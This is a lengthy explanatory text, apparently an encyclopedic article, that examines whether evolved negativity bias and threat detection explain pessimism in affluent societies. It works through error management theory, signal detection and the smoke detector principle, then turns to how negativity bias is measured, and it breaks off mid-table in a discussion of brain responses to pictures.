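# Negativity bias and threat detection as explanations of pessimism amid abundance

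## The claim that minds built for danger misread good times

Negativity bias is the tendency for bad things to affect attention, judgement, memory or feeling more than good things of equal size. Threat detection is noticing a danger, such as a snake in the grass or an angry face, and getting ready to deal with it. Psychologists study both as features of individual minds, but some popular writers on human progress use them to explain why so many people in rich, safe societies expect things to get worse. The best known are the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions; his co-author, the journalist Steven Kotler; and the British science writer Matt Ridley.

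By most material measures, life has improved enormously. Big Think's *Our Future of Abundance* (2012), an account of Diamandis and Kotler's first book, repeats their point that Americans below the poverty line live far better than the richest Americans of a century earlier, with electricity, plumbing and refrigeration. Kotler and Diamandis write in *Technology Solved Scarcity*, a summary of their latest book, that more than a billion people worldwide have gained electricity in the past twenty years and more than two billion have gained safe drinking water. Yet in survey after survey, many people in rich countries say that their country, or the world, is getting worse.

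### The explanation as its advocates give it

*Abundance* (2012), by Diamandis and Kotler, centres the argument on the amygdala, a small cluster of neurons deep in the brain that plays a part in fear. They describe it as an early warning system that evolved when threats were immediate, "of the tiger-in-the-bush variety". Many modern dangers are only probable, such as an economic slump or a terrorist attack. The amygdala, they write, cannot tell the difference, and the alarm does not shut off "until the potential danger has vanished completely". The possibility of a recession never quite goes away as a tiger does, so the alarm stays on. News outlets compete for attention with stories that trigger it, and people feel under siege although, in the book's words, "the industrialized world has never been safer".

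In their second book on the theme, *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) give a partly different explanation. They list dozens of technologies that earlier generations would have considered miracles, then ask why nobody feels blessed. One answer is that people get used to them: "We don't call these miracles. We call them Tuesday." Another draws on the cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner, who found that people understand unfamiliar things by mapping them onto the structure of familiar ones, as when they picture an atom as a tiny solar system. Diamandis and Kotler argue that modern technology has advanced faster than people can find comparisons for it, and that without one "the wonders of the world register as fear and confusion".

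Their third answer is about prediction. The brain constantly forecasts what will happen next to save energy. If you expect a door to be open, you walk through without noticing, but if it is locked, your body releases stress hormones. When the world changes rapidly, more of these predictions fail, which causes more stress.

Kotler and Diamandis state the evolutionary premise most plainly in their own summary of the book. For most of human history, they write, missing a danger meant death, while missing happiness meant only less happiness, so people came to give threats too much weight. Kirkus Reviews' *We Are as Gods* highlights a line that sums up the thesis, in which humanity is steering its new tools, including AI, "with software tuned to life on the savanna".

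Ridley is less sure of himself. Readers ask him about pessimism more than about anything else, and Ridley, in *To cheer people up tell them things are OK*, calls his answers "weak and confused". He gives five:

- The media dwell on bad news.
- Excess caution paid off in a dangerous past and had few drawbacks.
- Nostalgia gilds earlier times.
- The past is certain and ended well for everyone now alive, whereas the future is open.
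- People know they will die and, narcissistically, want the world to end when they do.

Ridley admits to quite liking the last of these five explanations. Evolved caution is one of the five, but he gives it more weight in a newspaper column, *The bias towards bad news is getting worse, and affecting how we act*. There he suggests that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, probably kept people safe on the African savannah.

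Ridley also printed a reply from the writer Steve Budiansky, who explains pessimism without an evolved bias. Budiansky argues that children start out enthusiastic, but then toys break, the pony turns out to be hard work, and people with something to sell prove unreliable. By adulthood, they have learned to distrust anyone who promises that everything will be wonderful. If he is right, some apparent pessimism is a partly justified wariness of optimists, learned during a person's lifetime.

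### Three claims that usually travel together

The advocates move freely between three ideas that would need different evidence.

One version of the claim is that people don't notice abundance, because whatever works as expected draws no attention. This is plausible, but it explains indifference rather than pessimism. A person who never thinks about clean tap water has no reason to expect it to get worse, so the pessimism must have another cause.

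Another claim is that people keep finding threats when few remain, like an alarm that never shuts off. If this is true, people in very safe places should worry roughly as much as people in dangerous ones, but about smaller or more remote things. That would explain their pessimism, but it wouldn't show whether they also appreciate their comforts.

The most ambitious idea is that people fear abundance itself, or the change that brings it. This seems to conflict with the claim that people don't notice abundance, since they can't fear a change they haven't noticed. Both can be true if people fear new things and lose that fear as they get used to them. Someone could then take a phone for granted and still dread a household robot.

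The prediction argument supports this last claim only if people also treat surprises as bad by default. Some failed predictions are welcome, such as finding a door open when you expected it to be locked, so failed predictions alone wouldn't produce dread. Some fear of change may also be accurate, as when a worker correctly expects a machine to take their job.

### From ancestral danger to shared pessimism

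Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. In the environments where humans evolved, failing to respond to a real danger (a miss) cost more than responding to an absent one (a false alarm).
2. Selection therefore left individuals with a bias towards danger.
3. The same minds register safety and gain poorly.
4. Many such minds together produce a shared belief that things are getting worse.

The step about which errors did our ancestors more harm rests on error management theory, which holds that selection favours biases towards the less harmful error. *The Paranoid Optimist*, by Haselton and Nettle (2006), two psychologists who developed the theory, gives the standard example that it is better to mistake a stick for a snake than a snake for a stick. To use the theory, one has to show that the judgement in question was uncertain and that the difference in harm recurred over many generations.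 One also has to specify the kind of judgement, because the same logic predicts optimism wherever a missed opportunity did more harm than a failed attempt, which is why the title pairs paranoia with optimism. A dangerous past does not by itself imply pessimism about everything, including national economies, which our ancestors never had to forecast.

Getting from there to a bias in living people requires experimental evidence that people today respond more strongly to bad things than to good things of the same size, and also evidence of where that bias came from. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) defines an adaptation as an inherited, reliably developing characteristic that spread through natural selection because it helped its bearers, directly or indirectly, to reproduce. It distinguishes adaptations from random noise and from by-products, which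 solve no problem of survival or reproduction but come along with traits that do. The navel, for example, is a by-product of the umbilical cord. To argue that a trait is an adaptation, a researcher must show that it has features, such as economy, precision and reliability, that would be very unlikely to arise by chance or as a side effect.

Under this scheme, pessimism about one's country is at most a by-product. Advocates treat it as a side effect of the quick response to danger, which may itself be an adaptation.

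A bias towards danger does not imply that people register safety and gain poorly. A walker who jumps at a stick may relax a second later and enjoy the view. Researchers would have to measure separately how fast fear fades once a danger has gone and how much weight people give to gains. Kotler and Diamandis link the bias to a neglect of good things by remarking that missing out on happiness did little harm. That may be true of happiness, but it is less obviously true of food or mates, because selection would have worked against people who ignored them.

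The last step goes from individuals to populations, and a bias in each person may not be enough to distort what a population believes. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) models people who choose one after another. Each receives a private, imperfect clue about the state of the world and can see what earlier people chose. When everyone had a bias in reading the clues, beliefs moved consistently away from the truth only if the bias was strong. With a weaker bias, beliefs often still moved toward the truth, though the bias could stop them from settling on it. It would also help to know whether the people with the strongest negativity bias are the most pessimistic about their country, and why pessimism differs between countries and decades when the inherited trait presumably does not.

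### Evolutionary mismatch

The advocates' talk of savannahs and old software is an appeal to evolutionary mismatch: a trait served fitness in past environments and serves it badly in the present one. Sceptics dismiss some explanations of this kind as "just-so stories". Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, find that too pessimistic. They argue that researchers can test claims of mismatch as thoroughly as other scientific hypotheses, and they set out what it takes to establish one. A researcher must identify the trait, the environment in which it evolved and the new environment, and then show that the trait does harm in the new one that it did not do in the old. (They also allow traits that were neutral or even harmful to begin with.)

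The model case for this claim comes from aquatic insects, some of which find water by the polarised light it reflects. They lay their eggs on solar panels because the panels polarise light even more strongly than water does. Adding white borders to the panels made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. Everything in this case can be measured, including the cue.

Human cases are harder, and Lloyd and colleagues use hardening of the arteries to show why. The disease may never have existed among early humans, so it cannot be the evolved trait. It results from evolved traits interacting with a modern diet, and researchers have to work out which traits and which parts of the diet are responsible. Pessimism has the same structure. The trait would be something like a low threshold for responding to danger, and the new environment would be a safe country with round-the-clock news. The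 harm is less clear. Kotler and Diamandis name stress, poor concentration and short tempers, and Lloyd and colleagues would accept a loss of well-being as harm. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines mismatch more narrowly, as a changed environment making a trait unable, or less able, to produce the effects for which selection favoured it. By that definition, a danger detector that still keeps people out of danger is not mismatched merely because it makes them miserable.

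The word "misread" also assumes that times are in fact good. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, warn against treating all strain as mismatch, since anxiety is a normal and useful response to a threat. They apply the concept to a world of interlocking crises, in which economic insecurity, war and ecological damage pose real risks and digital media make those risks hard to ignore. They share Diamandis and Kotler's view of the evolved mind but hold nearly the opposite view of the times. Mismatch theory cannot settle which view of the times is correct, because that depends on evidence about the world.

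### Whose future, and belief or action

Personal pessimism concerns one's own life, such as health, income and family. Societal pessimism is the belief that one's country or the world is getting worse. A person can easily have one without the other, for example by expecting a promotion next year and national decline over the next ten. The advocates mostly want to explain the societal kind. A general bias towards danger would seem to predict both, and perhaps the personal kind more strongly, since ancestral dangers threatened one's own body and kin. Some evolutionary theory also points the other way. McKay and Dennett argue in *The Evolution of Misbelief* that positive illusions are false beliefs that are adaptive in themselves. An explanation of societal pessimism therefore has to account for why danger dominates when people think about their country, if it doesn't when they think about themselves.

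Ignorance of good news is different again. Ridley cites a survey in which only 1 per cent of respondents knew that extreme poverty had halved over twenty years. Not knowing this is a mistake about the past, mostly about distant places, and someone can make it while feeling cheerful about the future.

The other distinction is between a bias in belief and a bias in action. Efferson and colleagues illustrate it with a bet that offers a 1 per cent chance of winning $10,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing $1. The bet is worth about $99 on average, so it makes sense to accept. A person who accepts makes a "mistake" 99 times in 100 without believing anything false. The same reasoning applies to danger, where a small precaution can prevent an unlikely but serious harm. A woman who steps around a dark shape on a forest path in case it is a snake may know that it is probably a stick.

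Haselton and Nettle don't clearly separate belief from behaviour, since by "adopting a belief" they mean behaving or reasoning as if it were true. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that when one kind of error does more harm than another, this justifies only a cautious rule for acting. All else equal, accurate beliefs combined with a cautious rule do at least as well as distorted beliefs. Selection would favour the distortion only if something impeded accuracy, for instance if the necessary brain circuitry took too many resources to run.

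This matters for pessimism because pessimism is a belief. Locking the door or saving for a bad year doesn't prove that someone is pessimistic, since both can be sensible even when trouble is unlikely. McKay and Efferson say that an experiment on biased belief must make accurate and distorted beliefs lead to different choices, and they show how easily an experiment can fail to do this. In a study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett, people guessed whether the next item in a random sequence would be a hit or a miss, and they guessed as if hits came in streaks. But because the odds were even, every way of guessing had the same chance of success, so the guesses could not prove that anyone believed in the streaks. Opinion polls ask about belief directly, but telling a pollster that the country is in decline protects nobody, so the argument that needless caution does less harm than missed danger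 does not obviously apply to the answer.

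## Why a false alarm can be cheaper than a missed danger

Signal detection theory is a way of analysing decisions that rest on unclear evidence. It gives a mathematical form to the idea that needless caution does less harm than missed danger.

Suppose an impala hears a rustle behind a bush. Most rustles come from the wind or small animals, but a few come from lions, and the impala can judge only by loudness. Lions' rustles are louder on average than harmless ones. But if you draw the loudness of each kind as a bell curve, the curves overlap, because a strong gust can be louder than a lion moving quietly.

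The impala therefore needs a response threshold, in this case a loudness above which it runs. Running from a lion is a hit, staying put when a lion is there is a miss, and running from the wind is a false alarm. Staying put when there is only wind is also correct and does no harm. Lowering the threshold lets the impala escape more lions but also makes it run from more gusts of wind, and raising it does the reverse. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold prevents both errors.

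Better hearing would move the curves apart and reduce both errors at once. Researchers call the distance between the two averages sensitivity and measure it in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of each curve. Sensitivity and threshold can change separately. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an experiment on spotting rare targets, people who received negative feedback raised more false alarms than a control group, but there was no detectable difference in how well the two groups told targets from other items.

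### The smoke detector principle

The best threshold depends on the loss from each kind of error. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse named his answer after the smoke detector, which people let go off over burnt toast because they want it to catch every real fire. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) assigns a loss to each outcome. The loss from responding is R, whether or not there is a danger. The loss from failing to respond is D if the danger is real and zero if it isn't.

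Let p be the probability, once the animal has heard the noise, that a lion made it. Running costs R for certain. Staying costs D with probability p, which comes to p × D on average. Running is therefore the cheaper choice when R is less than p × D, or in other words when

p > R / D.

In Nesse's example, an animal burns 100 calories by running away, and a lion attack would do it harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Since 100 is 1 per cent of 10,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance, the expected harm from staying is equivalent to losing 200 calories, twice what running burns.

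Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms, but that these are normal. That figure is right only for noises exactly at the threshold for responding. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower.

The rule also assumes that running gives complete protection. If running prevented only half of the harm, the animal should run only when the chance of danger reaches 2 per cent. The effect of running on the animal's fitness may also change during the day. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, which models animals that listen to other species' alarms, starts from the standard assumption that each outcome has a fixed effect on lifetime fitness, then relaxes it to allow for dwindling energy reserves. An animal that has already fled ten times without eating may not have enough energy to flee again.

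An impala that stops to investigate a noise loses time, and if the noise came from a lion, the delay could be fatal. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts this argument of Nesse's with the example of a noise too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Panic is a fast, all-or-nothing response that prepares the animal before it knows what it is facing.

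Nesse's best evidence comes from medicine. Coughing, vomiting and fever protect the body, yet doctors can often suppress them without harming the patient, which suggests that many of these responses are unnecessary or stronger than needed. Suppressing them is occasionally disastrous, as when a patient who cannot cough properly after surgery develops pneumonia.

The evidence that anxiety protects people in the same way is weaker. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro (2023), in *The evolution of personality disorders*, cite a finding that people who were anxious at 13 had about a sixth of the usual risk of accidental death by age 40. But they also acknowledge plenty of evidence that neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and distress, damages health and shortens lives.

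In *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic*, Salali, Uysal and Bevan (2021) surveyed about 5,000 people in Britain and Turkey during the first wave of COVID-19. People who worried more about the pandemic reported taking more precautions, with a correlation of about 0.2 in each country. For general anxiety, which is closer to a gloomy temperament, the correlation was only 0.11 in Britain and 0.04 in Turkey. Respondents reported their current worry but the precautions they had taken at the start of the epidemic, so the survey cannot show that worry caused the precautions.

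### The same detector in a safer world

Nesse's 1 per cent is the probability of a lion after the animal has heard the noise. It depends on how common lions are as well as on how loud the noise is. The odds of a lion after the noise equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a noise of that loudness is if there is a lion than if there isn't.

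With Nesse's costs, fleeing is worthwhile once the probability of a lion reaches 1 per cent. If lions cause one rustle in 100, the probability is already 1 per cent before the impala considers loudness, so a likelihood ratio of 1 is enough to justify fleeing. If the two curves are also two standard deviations apart, the threshold is where they cross, halfway between the two averages. About 16 per cent of harmless noises and 84 per cent of lions' noises are louder than that.

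If lions become ten times rarer, they cause one rustle in 1,000. The odds before the noise are then 1 to 999, and raising them to 1 to 99 takes a likelihood ratio of 999/99, or about 10. The impala should still run at a 1 per cent chance of a lion, but it now takes a louder noise to make a lion that probable. The middle column below shows the results if the impala raises its noise threshold to match, and the last column shows the results if it keeps the old threshold.

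| | Lions cause 1 rustle in 100 | 1 in 1,000, threshold adjusted | 1 in 1,000, old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed | 1 | about 10 | 1 |
| Harmless noises that cause a false alarm | 16% | 1.6% | 16% |
| Lions detected (hits) | 84% | 44% | 84% |
| Alarms that are false | 95% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Average cost per rustle, in calories | 32.4 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

Over 100,000 rustles, the impala that adjusts runs about 1,600 times, down from about 16,500, and a slightly larger share of those runs are false alarms. It also misses more than half of the lions, but this policy still has the lowest total losses because there are so few lions.

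A high share of groundless fears is poor evidence that people are too fearful, because most alarms about rare dangers will be false even when the detector is good. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people inspected products with the help of an alarm whose sensitivity was 2.6 standard deviations. Half the products were faulty, and when the alarm signalled a fault it was right 90 per cent of the time. If only one in 1,000 had been faulty, the same alarm at the same setting would have been right less than 1 per cent of the time.

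Better evidence should also make false alarms rarer. If the curves lay three standard deviations apart instead of two, the adjusted impala in the safer world would detect 77 per cent of lions instead of 44, with slightly fewer false alarms. People in rich countries have weather forecasts, medical tests and crime statistics, so in principle they can tell real dangers from imaginary ones better than their ancestors could.

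The smoke detector principle predicts fewer alarms where there is less danger, so it does not, on its own, predict constant alarm in safe societies. Salali and colleagues likewise predict from the theory that people should have a lower threshold for alarm, and more anxiety, where there are many threats.

To explain constant alarm, we must also assume that the threshold failed to adjust, which would be a true mismatch. The impala with the old threshold loses more than twice as many calories per rustle as the one that adjusted. It would even do better to ignore every rustle, which would lose it only 10 calories on average.

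Selection should therefore have favoured adjustable thresholds wherever danger varied between places or seasons. Human thresholds may also have kept changing after the Stone Age. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011) point out in *Darwin in Mind* that many human genes have undergone recent selection and that people actively shape their own development. An animal's threshold could still fail to adjust during its lifetime, for instance if the animal stops exploring and never finds out that the lions have gone. People may also start to count milder things as threats when serious ones become rare.

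Alarms can be frequent without any mismatch if false ones do little harm. If running used 10 calories instead of 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lion would be enough to justify it, and the impala in the safer world would again run from 16 per cent of harmless noises. Perhaps abundance has the same effect on people, since an afternoon of worry does less harm to someone with a full fridge than it would have done to a hungry forager. But then the worry would be well calibrated, and Diamandis and Kotler's complaint that it does a lot of harm would be hard to sustain.

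### Why the same theory predicts optimism

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended this argument from danger to judgements about other people, starting with courtship. They reasoned that an ancestral man lost more by overlooking a woman's interest than by imagining it, while an ancestral woman lost more by trusting a man who then deserted her than by doubting a sincere one. They therefore expected men to overestimate women's sexual interest and women to underestimate men's commitment. Earlier research had already found the male bias. Haselton and Buss predicted the female bias, found it in a study of 217 people and replicated it in another of 289.

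Haselton and Nettle later put the theory into a general formula. The required likelihood ratio equals the odds against the danger, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. (A miss here costs what the animal loses by not having responded. For Nesse's impala that is 10,000 calories minus the 100 it saved by staying, so the formula gives 999 × 100/9,900, or about 10 again.)

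In one example, a place has nine sticks for every snake. If ignoring a snake does 50 times as much harm as fleeing from a stick, one should flee even from an object that looks over five times more like a stick than a snake. But the theory does not favour fear in itself, because the formula gives a bias *against* seeing snakes if they are rare and their bites are mild.

Natural selection favours hope where a failed attempt does little harm, as when a hunter wastes a morning. Haselton and Nettle therefore expect people to be too fearful about threats from outside and too hopeful about what they can achieve themselves. As support, they cite Frank McKenna's finding that people thought themselves less likely than average to have a car accident when they were driving, but not when they were passengers. They also cite Michael Hagerty's review of more than 70 studies from nine countries, in which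 people tended to believe that their own lives were getting better while life in their country was getting worse.

This fits the gap between personal and societal pessimism much better than a general bias towards danger does, but it is less clear that the theory explains the gap. A lack of control does not by itself make a miss worse than a false alarm. An ancestor who wrongly decided that the valley had no future might have abandoned good land and useful allies, which could have been worse than staying a season too long.

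### Cautious action without false belief

McKay and Efferson object that when one error does more harm than the other, this justifies cautious action but not false belief. Their objection applies to the impala too, which can correctly judge the chance of a lion at 2 per cent and still run. *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, 2014) defends people who take similar precautions. An alien who saw them fastening their seat belts would be wrong to think them paranoid.

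McKay and Efferson also argue that if error management theory explains only the caution, it adds little to what economists already knew from expected utility theory, in which a rational person weighs each outcome by its probability.

Even a modest difference in harm between a missed danger and a false alarm can make people who judge risk accurately behave very cautiously. Suppose someone always chooses the option with the lower expected harm. If both errors are equally harmful, they will take precautions when the probability of danger passes 50 per cent. If a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm, they will do so above 33 per cent, and if it is nine times as harmful, above 10 per cent.

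We can therefore learn little about a person's beliefs from their behaviour. Someone who becomes more careful may now think that the danger is more likely, or that missing it would do more harm, or they may be surer that a false alarm and a miss differ in how much harm they do. McKay and Efferson show that infinitely many combinations of these changes would produce the same behaviour.

Haselton and Nettle describe experiments by John Neuhoff in which listeners judged that sounds growing louder were closer, and moving faster, than matched sounds growing quieter. They count this as an adaptive bias because getting ready too early is better than getting ready too late. McKay and Efferson answer that judging the arrival time accurately and leaving a margin for safety would be better still. That is a good argument about the ideal design, but the listeners' judgements were themselves skewed, so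 the bias here seems to lie in perception. McKay and Efferson could explain this only if something kept the listeners from judging accurately.

*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) suggests several reasons why biased beliefs might have evolved instead of accurate ones. A biased belief might have taken fewer resources to produce, been faster to act on, or been easier to evolve from mechanisms the brain already had. Natural selection also cannot pass through a series of worse designs to reach a better one, so a crude bias could persist if every small change to it did harm.

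All of these are plausible. Speed is an especially plausible reason when there is a lion in the bushes, but a much weaker one for a distorted belief about the economy, which a person can ponder for years. The list also shows only how biased beliefs could have evolved, not that any particular one did. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, found recent evolutionary accounts of overconfidence and self-deception "still lacking in crucial regards". They suggest studying how the constraints themselves evolved, together with the mechanisms behind decisions.

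Efferson and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in a Zurich laboratory. About 670 people guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Everyone knew that red was half as likely as blue, and each person received a private clue that was right 60 per cent of the time. People guessed red much more often in sessions where wrongly guessing blue cost twice as much as wrongly guessing red.

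The researchers also varied the wording to look for an evolved bias. Some people read that their income would fall if they missed red, and others read "We will punish you". The harsher wording was meant to trigger a supposed ancestral tendency to suspect hidden agents, but it had no detectable effect. A line of text may be too weak to trigger such a tendency, so the result doesn't rule one out. But the experiment shows that people don't need an inherited bias to guard against the costlier error once they know the stakes.

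Even if selection did favour some false beliefs, they would still be false. Boudry and colleagues criticise researchers who infer that people with a bias are reasoning well because the bias helped our ancestors to reproduce. An inherited bias would likewise not justify a pessimist's false belief about the country.

### Whether the theory can fit any result

Error management theory explains both fear and confidence, and both suspicion and trust. Johnson and colleagues suggest that "most if not all psychological biases" fit it. They reason that two errors will almost never have been exactly equally harmful over evolutionary time, so there should be some bias in almost every kind of judgement. But nobody can measure how harmful those errors were, so a researcher who finds a bias can always propose that the opposite error used to be worse.

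People tend to underestimate their risk of illness, although the theory would seem to predict that they overestimate it, because missing a disease is dangerous. Haselton and Nettle admit the apparent contradiction, then reinterpret the finding as optimism about how well one's own efforts to stay healthy will work. They may be right, but the theory could have explained either finding.

The theory has led to some correct predictions. Haselton and Buss predicted women's scepticism before they looked for it, and they did not find the same bias in men. Other researchers predicted that people would underestimate how far their partners had forgiven them for an insult or a flirtation. Mark Schaller and colleagues also found that darkness strengthened stereotypes of other ethnic groups as violent but had little effect on stereotypes of them as lazy or ignorant, a difference that general gloom doesn't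 easily explain.

The theory is most convincing when there is independent evidence of how much harm each error does. For women's scepticism, Haselton and Nettle cite data from living traditional societies, where losing a father's support can more than double a child's risk of death. Those societies may not represent the past well, but the estimate doesn't come from the bias it is supposed to explain.

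Advocates of this explanation don't estimate whether false alarms about national decline do less harm than missed dangers. It also isn't obvious which ancestral error would correspond to being too pessimistic about a country of millions. And if surveys had found the opposite pattern, with people optimistic about their country and pessimistic about themselves, a defender could have said that confidence in the group kept people cooperating while worry about their own weaknesses kept them careful.

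## What negativity bias is and how it is measured

Psychologists have been collecting evidence of negativity bias since at least the 1960s. But the term covers several effects, and its definition requires comparing good and bad things of the same size, which is hard to establish.

### Four kinds of negativity bias

Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divide the effects into four kinds.

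Negative potency means that a bad event has more psychological effect than a good event of equal objective size. The displeasure of losing $100, for instance, is greater than the pleasure of winning $100. Rozin and Royzman also cite a study of American presidential elections in which the governing party lost votes because of economic downturns but gained almost none from upturns.

The next effect, called a steeper negative gradient, is that as events come closer, bad ones get worse faster than good ones get better. In 1948 the psychologist J. S. Brown measured how hard rats pulled towards food at the end of an alley, and how hard they pulled away from a place where they had received shocks. The pull away from the shock rose more sharply with nearness. This may tell us little about good and bad in general, because the rats' fear depended on how near they were to the place of the shock, while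 they were hungry wherever they were. If the effect holds for people, it counts against one part of the explanation of pessimism, because fear of a bad event should weaken more than hope for a good one when the event is decades away.

Negativity dominance concerns mixtures. Suppose someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. If both happen and the person feels bad overall, the loss has dominated. In symbols, where v is the value a person gives to something,

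v(A and B together) < v(A) + v(B).

The subjective value of the loss, v(A), already includes its extra weight, so dominance is a separate effect from potency. Rozin and Royzman give the example of a cockroach, which can ruin a delicious meal by touching it, although no delicacy can make a plate of cockroaches appetising.

They consider dominance the most robust of the four, but some of their evidence is informal. They asked 14 students to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. None would press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, no student gave a figure below 800. This result may show only that people think it wrong to hurt a stranger for someone else's enjoyment.

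Negative differentiation means that people draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. English has "pity", "sympathy" and "compassion" for sharing someone's distress, but no word specifically for sharing their happiness.

Kotler and Diamandis seem to mean potency when they write that people give threats too much weight. Dominance may matter more for opinions about a whole country, where good and bad news arrive together and one war could spoil the impression left by a decade of falling poverty.

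Rozin and Royzman admit exceptions to negativity bias. They think that memory, on balance, favours good experiences, and in their unpublished data, plain wins and losses of money did not reliably differ in impact. They also discuss the positivity offset, a tendency to judge neutral or weakly charged situations as mildly good. The psychologist John Cacioppo and colleagues built this tendency into a model of how people evaluate things. In a linear version of that model, a good thing of strength x produces a response of a + bx, and a bad thing of the same strength produces c + dx. The line for good things starts higher (a > c), but the line for bad things is steeper (d > b), so the response to bad things is stronger only when x exceeds (a − c)/(d − b). If most events in a safe country are weak, this model predicts that people there will be mildly cheerful most of the time.

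### The evidence that bad is stronger than good

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) makes the broadest claim. It reviews research on daily moods, marriage, friendship, learning, first impressions, health and many other topics, and concludes that bad things have stronger effects than good ones in almost every area. In one diary study, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the day after it. In another study, married people reported on their spouses' behaviour for two weeks. Unpleasant acts accounted for 65 per cent of the explained variation in marital satisfaction and pleasant acts for 25 per cent, although pleasant acts were about three times as common.

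Baumeister and colleagues e-mailed the members of a society of personality and social psychologists and started from the roughly 100 replies, because the topic was too broad for a systematic keyword search of the literature. They cared more about finding the same pattern in many areas than about how strong the evidence was in each.

The result is a narrative review, in which reviewers read studies and weigh them in prose. In a meta-analysis, researchers gather studies by fixed rules and pool the results statistically. A narrative review can show that an effect turns up in many places and with many methods, which makes it unlikely that one faulty method produced it, but it cannot show the effect's average size or how often researchers looked for it and found nothing. Psychologists answering an e-mail are also more likely to remember a striking difference between good and bad than a study that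 found none.

Baumeister and colleagues looked for exceptions and found no area in which good was consistently stronger than bad. The closest was people's expectations of the future, which tend to be optimistic. The researchers don't count this as a true exception, because people facing specific, imminent decisions still seem keener to avoid bad outcomes than to obtain good ones. Even so, the bias's weakness in expectations of the future makes it harder to use as an explanation of pessimism.

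### Making good and bad the same size

One well-known study in the review compared lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell whether winning a lottery is as large an event as being paralysed. If it is smaller, the study is not evidence of bias. The same uncertainty affects most comparisons of good and bad, and researchers have tried several ways to address it.

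*Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* used surveys of 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the United Kingdom, and found that falls in income affected well-being more than equal rises did. The researchers found that the diminishing value of money did not explain this difference. Each extra pound is usually worth a little less to its owner than the one before, so even without any bias, losing £1,000 would take away more than gaining £1,000 adds. The study is some of the best evidence for negative potency because the samples were large and the changes in income were real.

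Equal sums are still not necessarily equal events, since a pay cut may come with a demotion or an illness. The size of the sum can also change the result. *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses* found in three experiments that gains had more weight than losses when the sums were small. Results can also depend on whether people predict their feelings or report them as they happen. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, people expected losses in a gambling task to affect them more than equal wins, but when they gambled, the losses affected them less than they had predicted. Money also can't be used to compare things without a price, such as a war and a vaccine.

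Researchers can instead ask people how good or bad something feels. But McGraw, Larsen and colleagues (2010) argue in *Comparing Gains and Losses* that people naturally compare losses with other losses and gains with other gains. A "7" for pain and a "7" for pleasure may then stand for different amounts, just as "tall" means a different height for a child than for an adult. When people considered a coin toss for $200 and rated each outcome on an ordinary scale from bad to good, the pain of losing and the pleasure of winning were nearly identical. Losses had the greater effect when people compared them directly with gains on a common scale. Mellers and colleagues (2021) add that the pain of a loss can be greater than, equal to or less than the pleasure of a gain, depending on a person's starting point.

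Researchers who use ratings to choose a good event and a bad event that feel equally intense cannot then test for negative potency, because they have already matched the events on it. They can still test for dominance, or measure whether the bad event has a larger effect on something else, such as attention or brain activity.

### Brain responses to pictures

Ito, Larsen and colleagues (1998), in *Negative Information Weighs More Heavily on the Brain*, took unusual care to match good and bad pictures. They showed students pictures in sets of five, mostly of neutral objects such as a plate or a hair dryer. Some sets included a pleasant picture (a red Ferrari or people on a roller coaster) or an unpleasant one (a mutilated face or a handgun pointing at the viewer). The two kinds appeared equally often, and other students had rated them equally far from neutral and almost equally arousing, or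 emotionally stirring.

The researchers used scalp electrodes to record the late positive potential, a change in voltage that begins about a third of a second after a picture appears and is larger for pictures that matter more to the viewer. Among the 25 students with usable data, the potential averaged 10.90 microvolts for unpleasant pictures, 7.43 for pleasant ones and about 2.9 for neutral ones. The average for unpleasant pictures was 47 per cent higher than for pleasant ones, and the test statistic implies a large standardised difference of roughly 0.8.

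But this experiment used only two pictures of each kind, and the choice of pictures matters. In *The Negativity Bias in Affective Picture Processing*, Hilgard, Weinberg and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments, each with 20 pictures of each kind and 29 participants with usable data. Both experiments used the same threatening pictures, but the pleasant ones were "affiliative" scenes, such as babies and romantic couples, in one and thrilling scenes, such as ski-jumping and white-water rafting, in the other. People had rated the two pleasant sets almost equally pleasant, at about 7.3 on a nine-point scale.

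The researchers also varied how the pictures appeared. The table gives the average response in microvolts between 550 and 800 milliseconds after each picture. The effect size, d, is the difference measured in standard deviations, and a positive d means a stronger response to threat.

| How the pictures appeared | Threatening and affiliative | Threatening and thrilling |
|---|---|---|
| One emotional picture among four neutral ones | 6.43 and 5.96 (d = 0.12) | 7.06 and 5.80 (d = 0.30) |
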